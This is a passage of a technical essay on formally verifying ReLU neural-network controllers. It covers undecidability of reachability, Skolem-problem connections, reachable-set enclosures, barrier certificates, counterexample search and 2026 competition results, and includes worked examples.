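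The procedure provides no way to know in advance whether it will stop. Asarin and Bouajjani showed that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system is robustly safe.

A very simple program can fail to be robust. The program `0 GOTO(0); 1 STOP` stays on line 0 forever, and its network returns every state unchanged. But if noise adds 0.001 to the line number in each step, the system reaches STOP after a thousand steps. It reached STOP in a similar way in the previous section, when it started slightly above zero.

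This result is consistent with that of Kilian and Siegelmann, whose sigmoid network has undecidable reachability despite a wide gap between ¼ and ¾, because their gap is a tolerance only in the final output and the run itself has to be exact. Bournez and colleagues similarly show that, for ReLU networks of width 4 with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can approximate the smallest output over all starts and steps to within a fixed error below ¼. A tolerance makes the problem decidable only if it applies to every step, because then the noise erases the later digits in which the machine stores its data.

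### Loops that pull states together

In the tape encoding, removing a digit multiplies the distance between two states by 4. Many controllers have the opposite purpose and bring the system to one desired state from wherever it starts. Let C(x) be the next state after x, and suppose that for some λ < 1

|C(x) − C(y)| ≤ λ|x − y| for all states x and y.

Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that there is exactly one state x* with C(x*) = x* and that every run converges to it. Let D be the largest distance between x* and a starting state, and let r be the distance from x* to the boundary of the target. After k steps, every run is within λ^k·D of x*. Once λ^k·D is smaller than r, all runs are on the same side of the boundary as x* and stay there.

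This gives a decision procedure whenever r > 0. If x* is in the target, the answer is "yes". If it isn't, we only have to check the steps before λ^k·D drops below r. For λ = 0.9, D = 1 and r = 0.01, this happens at step 44, because 0.9^43 is about 0.0108 and 0.9^44 is about 0.0097, so it is enough to check steps 0 to 43.

An algorithm can also compute λ and x*. A ReLU network with the copying plant is affine on each of finitely many pieces, so λ is the largest factor by which the map scales distances on any piece. We find x* by solving C(x) = x on each piece.

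The original cruise control, which has a different plant, is another example. Each step multiplies the distance to 30 by ¾ when the speed is below 30 and by ½ when it is above, so λ = ¾. With starting speeds from 20 to 28 and the target v ≥ 31, we have D = 10 and r = 1. Since (¾)^9·10 is about 0.75, which is less than r, we can stop after checking steps 0 to 8. Without this bound, the search for a bad state would never end on this system.

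The condition excludes every controller that has to remember something about its starting state or repeat a cycle. When λ = 1, distances never grow but need not shrink. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks of this kind can't reproduce their hardness results, because such networks can't magnify the later digits of a number, but they list this as an open problem.

The case r = 0 is a real exception too. If the target is v ≥ 30, the cruise control's fixed point lies on the boundary. We can still find the answer there by hand, but in higher dimensions this case includes a famous open problem, which is to decide whether a linear loop x′ = Ax ever reaches a state with c·x = 0, for some fixed vector c. If we replace A by sA, with s > 0 small enough, the loop pulls all states towards 0. This multiplies the state after k steps by s^k, which doesn't change whether c·x is 0. So a method that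 decides the case r = 0 for loops that pull states together would also solve the open problem.

### Linear loops and the Skolem Problem

A network whose neurons never switch between active and inactive computes an affine function, so it cannot simulate a counter machine as described above. Reachability in such a loop still leads to a question that number theorists have studied for almost a century.

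In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed weighted sum of the d terms before it, where the smallest possible d is the order of the sequence. The Skolem Problem is to decide whether a given sequence of this kind contains a zero. Take, for example, the rule

u_{n+2} = u_{n+1} − 2u_n

with u_0 = −5 and u_1 = 2. The sequence begins −5, 2, 12, 8, −16, −32, 0, 64. As a control loop, it has two state variables, the step (x, y) → (y, y − 2x), the start (−5, 2) and the target x = 0, which it reaches after six steps.

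In general, d state variables hold the last d terms, and the target is a hyperplane, the set of points that satisfy one linear equation. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) treats the two problems as equivalent when the hyperplane passes through the origin. The problem is much easier when the target is a single point, and Kannan and Lipton found a polynomial-time algorithm for that case in the 1980s.

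As of late 2026, the Skolem Problem is decidable up to order 4 and open from order 5. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, July 2026) and *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (September 2026) both report this, and *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (November 2026) also treats the general problem as unsettled. Terence Tao has called this situation "faintly outrageous". The survey contains a specific sequence of order 6 that its authors can't decide.

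A simulation finds a zero if there is one, so the hard part is proving that there is none. By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the positions of the zeros consist of a finite set and finitely many complete arithmetic progressions, such as every third position. But as *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) explains, none of the known proofs gives a way to compute the finite set, so we don't know how long to run the simulation before concluding that there is no zero.

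Remainders sometimes prove that a sequence never reaches zero. If we start the sequence above with 1 and 1 instead, it continues −1, −3, −1, 5. Each new term is an odd number minus an even one, so every term is odd and none is zero. This method fails for the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, although they are all positive. If we extend them backwards, the term before the first 1 is 0. The remainders on division by any m repeat in both directions, so some later term also has remainder 0.

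The known algorithm for orders up to 4 relies on deep results about logarithms of algebraic numbers. Bacik and colleagues report that a randomised algorithm can solve these cases in polynomial time. It always recognises a sequence that contains a zero. It has a small probability of wrongly reporting a zero in other sequences, which can be reduced by running the algorithm repeatedly.

For higher orders, mathematicians have restricted the positions instead of the sequences. A Universal Skolem Set is an infinite set of positions for which an algorithm can decide whether any given sequence has a zero at one of them, though the sequence may still have a zero outside the set. The survey describes such a set with density one, meaning that its share of the whole numbers up to n approaches 1 as n grows.

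Other results assume unproved conjectures. An algorithm for all orders exists if a strong conjecture about gaps between prime numbers is true. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* points out that this algorithm is impractical and that its answers might be wrong if the conjecture is false.

Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable again, but not necessarily easy. *On the Complexity of the Skolem Problem at Low Orders* (2025) notes that the bounded version is NP-hard when the order can grow.

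Engineers more often specify bad states by an inequality, such as a speed above a limit. The corresponding question for a linear loop is the Positivity Problem, which asks whether all terms of a linear recurrence sequence are at least 0. It is decidable up to order 5, and Bacik and colleagues explain that an algorithm for order 6 would require major new results on how well fractions approximate certain numbers. The Positivity Problem is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem, because a sequence of whole numbers u_n has no zero exactly when u_n² − 1 is never negative, and the values u_n² − 1 also form a linear recurrence sequence.

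So a verifier that decided reachability for all linear loops would solve both problems. Nobody has shown that such a verifier is impossible, whereas reachability is known to be undecidable for ReLU networks that switch.

### One dimension and very narrow networks

The undecidability proofs need at least two state variables. Koiran and colleagues left the one-variable case open for piecewise-affine maps in 1994, and it is still unsolved. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* showed that an algorithm exists for such maps when they have two pieces and never send two points to the same place. In October 2026, Bournez and colleagues still counted low-dimensional piecewise-affine maps among the sources of "stubborn open problems".

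A small example suggests why. Let

N(x) = (3/2)·max(x, 0) − 3·max(x − ½, 0),

which on the interval from 0 to 1 is 1.5 times the distance to the nearer end. From ½, the system goes to ¾, 3/8, 9/16, 21/32, 33/64 and 93/128. The denominator doubles in each step and the numerator stays odd, so no state ever recurs. If the target is a single fraction, its denominator tells us the only step at which the system could reach it. If the target is an interval, the denominators are no help, and we can't wait for the run to repeat itself.

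Reachability is decidable for an unlimited number of steps if each hidden layer has only one neuron. The whole state then passes through a single number in each step, and the network acts on this number by a continuous monotone function f.

If f is increasing, it maps an interval of possible values to another interval, whose endpoints are the images of the old endpoints. Each endpoint moves in only one direction, because f(x) ≥ x implies f(f(x)) ≥ f(x). It therefore either approaches a fixed point of f or grows without limit. The target corresponds to an interval [a, b], and the system can be in the target at a given step exactly when the upper endpoint of the possible values is at least a and the lower endpoint is at most b.

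Each of these two conditions changes truth value at most once. If the endpoint's limit lies beyond the threshold, simulation finds the change. If the limit is the threshold itself, the endpoint reaches it in finitely many steps only if it starts there or if f is constant on the side of the fixed point from which the endpoint approaches. So we can calculate both conditions for all steps and compare them. If f is decreasing, applying it twice gives an increasing function, so we treat even and odd steps separately.

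Bournez and colleagues showed that the width-1 problem can be solved in polynomial time when the step limit is written in unary. They list the width-2 problem as open even for a single pass. With unlimited passes, the width-2 problem is at least as hard as the one-dimensional problem for continuous maps, because networks with two neurons per layer can compute any continuous piecewise-affine function from [0, 1] to itself.

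Reachability with unlimited passes is undecidable at width 3. The 2025 network that carries out one step of a Turing machine has width 3, and the flag that required a fourth neuron is unnecessary if the only starting point is a valid encoding.

The one-pass problem is hard for narrow networks because one real number can store many truth values. Bournez and colleagues store them in the same base-4 encoding as the tapes, one digit per truth value. A network of width 3 can read the digits in turn and check a list of clauses. If the input may be any number from 0 to 1, the network must also reject inputs that are not valid encodings. A width-2 gadget does this by applying the same map n times, and its output is 0 only very close to the 2^n valid inputs. The network needs a fourth neuron per layer to carry the gadget's result. The problem is therefore NP-complete at width 3 on valid encodings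 and at width 4 on the whole interval.

| Restriction | Status of reachability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At most T steps, T in unary | NP-complete at width 4 | Bournez and colleagues |
| At most T steps, T in binary | NEXP-complete at width 4 | Bournez and colleagues |
| Fixed-precision numbers | Decidable; PSPACE-complete if the number of state variables can grow | Argument above |
| State in the unit cube, system either unsafe or robustly safe | Decidable | Fränzle; Asarin and Bouajjani |
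| Each step shrinks distances by λ < 1, fixed point not on the target's boundary | Decidable in a number of steps known in advance | Argument above |
| Linear loop, target a hyperplane through the origin | Decidable up to order 4, open from order 5 | Bacik and colleagues |
| Linear loop, target a half-space bounded by such a hyperplane | Decidable up to order 5, open from order 6 | Bacik and colleagues |
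| One state variable | Open | *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* |
| Width 1 | Decidable; polynomial time with T in unary | Argument above; Bournez and colleagues |
| Width 2 | Open | Bournez and colleagues |
| Width 3, one encoded start | Undecidable | Follows from the 2025 simulation by Bournez and colleagues |

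## Verifying a real controller in spite of the theorem

Verifying one particular controller is easier than designing an algorithm that must be right about every system. We can enclose the reachable states step by step, find an inductive invariant, or search for a run that reaches a bad state. Any of these procedures may end without an answer, and their answers prove different things.

A system with one state variable is enough to try all three. Let the plant be x′ = 1.2x + u, so that without control the state moves away from 0 by a fifth in each step. The controller is the ReLU network

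u = −½ + max(½ − x, 0) − max(−½ − x, 0).

It pushes the state towards 0, but like a real motor it has limited force:

| State | Control input u | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −½ | ½ | 1.2x + ½ |
| −½ ≤ x ≤ ½ | −x | 0.2x |
| x ≥ ½ | −½ | 1.2x − ½ |

The bad states are those with x ≥ 3. At x = 2.5 the push cancels the growth, since 1.2·2.5 − ½ = 2.5. A state that starts between −2.5 and 2.5 approaches 0. A state that starts at 2.5 + d, with d > 0, moves to 2.5 + 1.2d, then to 2.5 + 1.44d, and eventually past 3. We therefore know the right answer for every start and can compare it with each procedure's result.

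### Enclosing the reachable states

The exact set of reachable states breaks into more and more pieces as neurons switch, and for a plant with a cosine the pieces are not even polyhedra. Most tools therefore compute simpler sets that are slightly too large:

1. Enclose the initial set in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Enclose all outputs of the network over this shape.
3. Enclose all next states of the plant.
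4. Check whether the result overlaps the bad states, and repeat from step 2 until the chosen horizon.

If no enclosing set overlaps the bad states, the system stays safe up to the horizon for every permitted start. If one does, the answer is "unknown", because the system may never reach the states in the overlap.

Suppose our system starts between −2 and 2, so the control input is between −½ and ½. If we bound the state and the input separately, we make the same error as in the cruise-control example. The bound on the next state is 1.2·2 + ½ = 2.9, although the true maximum is 1.9. One step later the bound is 1.2·2.9 + ½ = 3.98, and the answer is "unknown" even though the system is safe forever.

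A zonotope can retain the connection between x and u. It consists of all points c + a_1g_1 + … + a_mg_m, where the centre c and the generators g_i are fixed vectors and each a_i may be any number from −1 to 1. For x between −2 and 2, our controller's output always lies within 0.3 of −0.4x, so all pairs (x, u) lie in the zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (2, −0.8) and (0, 0.3). The plant turns these generators into 1.2·2 − 0.8 = 1.6 and 0.3, so the next state is at most 1.9. This bound is exact, but it depends on a good choice of line. With −0.25x instead, the error is up to 0.375 and the bound is 2.275.

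With several state variables, the shape of the set can also cause errors. If a plant rotates a square about its centre by 45 degrees in each step, a box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If we then rotate that box in the next step, draw a new box around it, and continue this way, the box is 16 times as wide as the square after eight steps, although the square is back where it started. This growth is called wrapping error. A zonotope avoids it here because we can rotate its generators exactly. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) say wrapping is the likely reason their tool CLIPPER, which uses boxes, took 79 seconds on a steered vehicle when the zonotope tool CORA took 13.

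Errors also compound, because a larger set is harder to approximate and so adds more error at the next step. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) warned in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that simply connecting a tool for networks to a tool for differential equations leads to "severe overestimation errors". The problem is easy to spot because the enclosing sets keep widening while simulated runs stay close together.

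The usual remedy is to split the set. In our example, even plain intervals recover the bound of 1.9 if we split at −½ and ½. The control input is constant on the two outer pieces, so their bounds are exact, and the middle piece gives at most 1.2·½ + ½ = 1.1. CLIPPER chooses its splits automatically. When a bound is too loose, it either divides the set of states at some time step or treats a neuron's active and inactive cases separately. Splitting takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, since halving each of 12 state variables already produces 4,096 boxes.

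### Finding an invariant and checking a single step

A proof for 50 steps says nothing about step 51. An inductive invariant covers every step, and we can look for one as follows:

1. Propose a set I that contains every start and no bad state.
2. Ask a solver whether some state in I has a successor outside I.
3. If the solver finds one, change I or retrain the controller, and ask again.

For our system, let I be the interval from −2 to 2. By the three rows of the table, the next states lie between −1.9 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, and between 0.1 and 1.9. All of these ranges are inside I, so the system is safe from these starting states for any number of steps.

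The zonotope's first enclosing set, from −1.9 to 1.9, already proved this because it lies inside the initial set. A tool that finds an enclosing set inside an earlier one can stop and report safety for all time.

If we had proposed the interval from −2.6 to 2.6, the solver would have returned x = 2.6, whose successor, 2.62, is outside the interval. This shows only that the interval is not an invariant. The system is still safe if it always starts between −1 and 1, and we can prove this with the interval from −2 to 2.

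A barrier certificate describes the invariant by a function B. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every start.
- B(x) > 0 at every bad state.
- For some fixed λ between 0 and 1, B(x′) ≤ λB(x) whenever x is not a bad state and x′ is its successor.

B is at most 0 at the start of a run, and by the third condition it stays at most 0. The run therefore never reaches a bad state.

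For the interval from −2 to 2, the obvious candidate is B(x) = |x| − 2, but it fails the third condition. At x = 2.9 its value is 0.9, and one step later it is 0.98. No run from our initial set ever visits 2.9, but the condition applies there too. The function

B(x) = min(|x|, 2.5) − 2

works with λ = 1. Up to a distance of 2.5 from 0, the distance never grows, and beyond that B is constant. We could also keep the simpler function and require the third condition only where B(x) ≤ 0, which is all that the safety argument uses.

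For systems with many variables, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. Training only makes the conditions hold at the sampled states, and *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) points out that the result is not guaranteed to be a true barrier function. A solver therefore has to check the conditions everywhere, and researchers add each counterexample it finds to the training data.

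Many methods do this check with SMT solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that these solvers scale poorly to deep networks. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check the certificate while the system is running, and only over the region just ahead of the system's current state. This can provide a timely warning, but the guarantee covers only a finite look-ahead.

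If the search keeps producing candidates that fail, the result is "unknown". A different kind of certificate may succeed, but every kind that an algorithm can check fails for some safe system.

### Searching for a counterexample

To show that a controller is unsafe, we need only one run that enters a bad state. We look for one by choosing starting states and simulating the system. Because a simulation contains rounding errors, we then enclose the suspicious run in small sets. If one of these sets lies entirely among the bad states, the violation is real. If we find no bad run, we have learned nothing about the starting states and steps we didn't try.

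From x = 2.6, the state of our system after k steps is 2.5 + 0.1·1.2^k:

| Step | State |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.600 |
| 4 | 2.707 |
| 8 | 2.930 |
| 9 | 3.016 |

An eight-step check correctly finds no bad state, because the system first reaches one at step 9. From 2.51 it takes 22 steps, and we can make the delay as long as we like by starting closer to 2.5. The eight-step run still gives some warning, since the state rises by more at each step than at the one before. If a run is still heading towards the bad states when the test ends, that is a reason to extend the horizon.

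Random starts are a weak test here. Suppose the system may start anywhere from −2.6 to 2.6 and we simulate nine steps. Only starts above about 2.597 reach a bad state in that time, which is roughly one start in 1,700. A hundred random runs have a 94 percent chance of missing all of them. Trying the two ends of the interval finds the problem, so it makes sense to include the corners of the initial set among the simulated starts.

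### Results from the 2026 competition

Developers of verification tools compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools ran on the same hardware. Christian Schilling, the co-author of the undecidability theorem, helped develop one of these tools, JuliaReach.

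There were 12 benchmarks, including cars, aircraft, pendulums and a docking spacecraft. Most of the plants move in continuous time, while the controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output in between. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Some benchmarks have several versions, so the tables in the report list up to 23 instances for a tool:

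| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The counts can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools attempted different instances. The attitude-control entry for immrax is also doubtful, because the result is listed as falsified in the table but is given as verified in the text.

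Each verified result covers a limited time of at most 20 seconds. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, the task is to verify that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed 305 seconds to verify a controller with five layers of 20 neurons, using the tool NNV, which did not take part in 2026. JuliaReach now takes half a second for the same task, and CORA and CROWN-Reach take about three seconds, though on a different computer.

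The quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, was much harder. Its controller has to bring it to a certain height within five seconds. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, after splitting the initial set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach was not precise enough to verify the controller from the full initial set. It succeeded only on a smaller set, with the ranges of six variables cut to a hundredth of their width, which has a trillionth of the original volume.

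How a controller was trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states. An engineer who can still retrain a controller may save more time by doing so than by tuning the verifier.

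Some of the controllers are unsafe. JuliaReach found counterexamples for the airplane controller and one of the double-pendulum controllers by starting at the highest permitted value of every variable, and CROWN-Reach found its counterexample for the pendulum at the same corner of the initial set. CORA first simulates random runs, then encloses any run that violates the specification to confirm the violation.

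No tool verified or falsified the spacecraft benchmark as stated. Simulations look stable, but CORA's enclosing sets grow uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety condition, which allows the spacecraft to fly faster the further it is from its target.

### Controllers with proofs for all time

The competition tools work with a fixed horizon. To go beyond it, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, used an invariant for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Every 12 hours, it chooses a new dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

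Let C be the highest safe concentration, and let g be the most that one unit of the drug can raise the concentration. The network's dose f(c) at concentration c has to satisfy

c + g·f(c) ≤ C for every c from 0 to C.

The solver Marabou checks this condition, which involves only a single pass through the network. The proof assistant Rocq then checks an argument by induction over the number of doses. By the time of each new dose, the effect of the earlier ones has passed its peak and can only decline. The total concentration therefore never exceeds the concentration c at that moment plus the peak of the new dose. The condition keeps this sum below C, so the concentration stays below C however long the treatment lasts.

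The proof simplifies the body to a single well-mixed volume, and Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom without checking it. The theorem adds up only the doses the controller gives. Any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is missing from the total, so the bound applies to the full concentration only for a patient who starts with none. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections.

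A check of this kind can also expose a bad controller. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied networks that drive a car behind another by braking, idling or accelerating. Their invariant requires the cars to be at least a car length apart, and to still be so if both braked to a standstill. Using the proof tool KeYmaera X, they derived a condition on each action that keeps the car inside this invariant forever. They then used a solver to search for states in which the network violates the condition.

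For the first network, the solver found 14,917 regions of such states in 3.6 hours. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. Cars had rarely braked hard in the simulator used to train the network.

They then trained a smaller network with more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated braking tests, but the solver still found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour. Simulations started in these regions led to thousands of crashes.

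Prebet and colleagues also made the first network usable by adding a monitor, which checks every action against the proved condition and brakes if the action violates it. In 1,000 tests with a braking car in front, the network alone crashed 996 times, and the network with the monitor never crashed. The safety proof applies to the network and the monitor together, so the network itself doesn't have to improve.

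A certificate also becomes invalid if new bad states appear, such as a rock on a robot's usual path. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle, and change the controller there if necessary. They also check that runs can enter and leave the box safely. The method succeeded on all of their tests, which covered four benchmarks and five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything from scratch failed in most cases, and took 17.3 times as long on average when it succeeded. The repaired controllers earned 16.2 percent less reward than the originals.

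### How to word the result

For our example, we can make two claims:

> In exact arithmetic, the system x′ = 1.2x + u with this controller never reaches x ≥ 3 from any initial state with −2 ≤ x ≤ 2.

> From x = 2.6, the same system does not reach x ≥ 3 within eight steps.

The second claim is false without the words "within eight steps". Calling the controller "verified" without stating the horizon is wrong for the same reason.

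A verification claim should also state the initial set. CORA's table of results marks the cart-pole benchmark as verified, with an asterisk to show that the initial set was made smaller. The range of each of the four variables is 40 percent of its original width, so the smaller set has less than 3 percent of the original volume.

Whether the system is safe can depend on the parameters of the plant model. If the growth factor in our example is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the interval from −2 to 2 is still an invariant, because 1.25·2 − ½ = 2. If it is 1.3, the system goes from 2 to 2.1, 2.23, 2.40, 2.62, 2.90 and 3.28, and reaches a bad state after six steps. When we have only measured the parameters approximately, it is therefore worth proving safety for a range of values.

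Whether a system meets its specification can also depend on how time is modeled. Three of the competition tools verified the single pendulum with a controller that holds its output between readings. With a controller that reacts continuously, immrax found a run that violates the same specification. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps, and the specification fails in their version too. These results can all be right, since they concern different systems.

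We should also say whether the proof covers the arithmetic of the actual device, because rounding can make a safe system unsafe. In our example, the successors of the interval from −2 to 2 stay 0.1 away from its ends. This margin is far larger than any rounding error in double precision, and also covers a disturbance of up to 0.1 in every step. The interval from −2.5 to 2.5 is also an invariant but has no margin, so at 2.5 even the smallest upward disturbance puts the system on a path to the bad states.

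Simulators have numerical errors. In some simulations by Prebet and colleagues, the car crashed even though it braked as the proof required. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps.

"Unknown" means that a particular tool, with particular settings, found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it is not evidence that the system is safe or unsafe. CORA returned "unknown" for one of the double-pendulum controllers after six seconds. CROWN-Reach verified the same controller in 67 seconds by splitting the initial set into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach verified it in 14 minutes with 72 boxes. When the answer is "unknown", it is useful to report the last step up to which the enclosing sets stayed clear of the bad states, because the system is proved safe up to that step.
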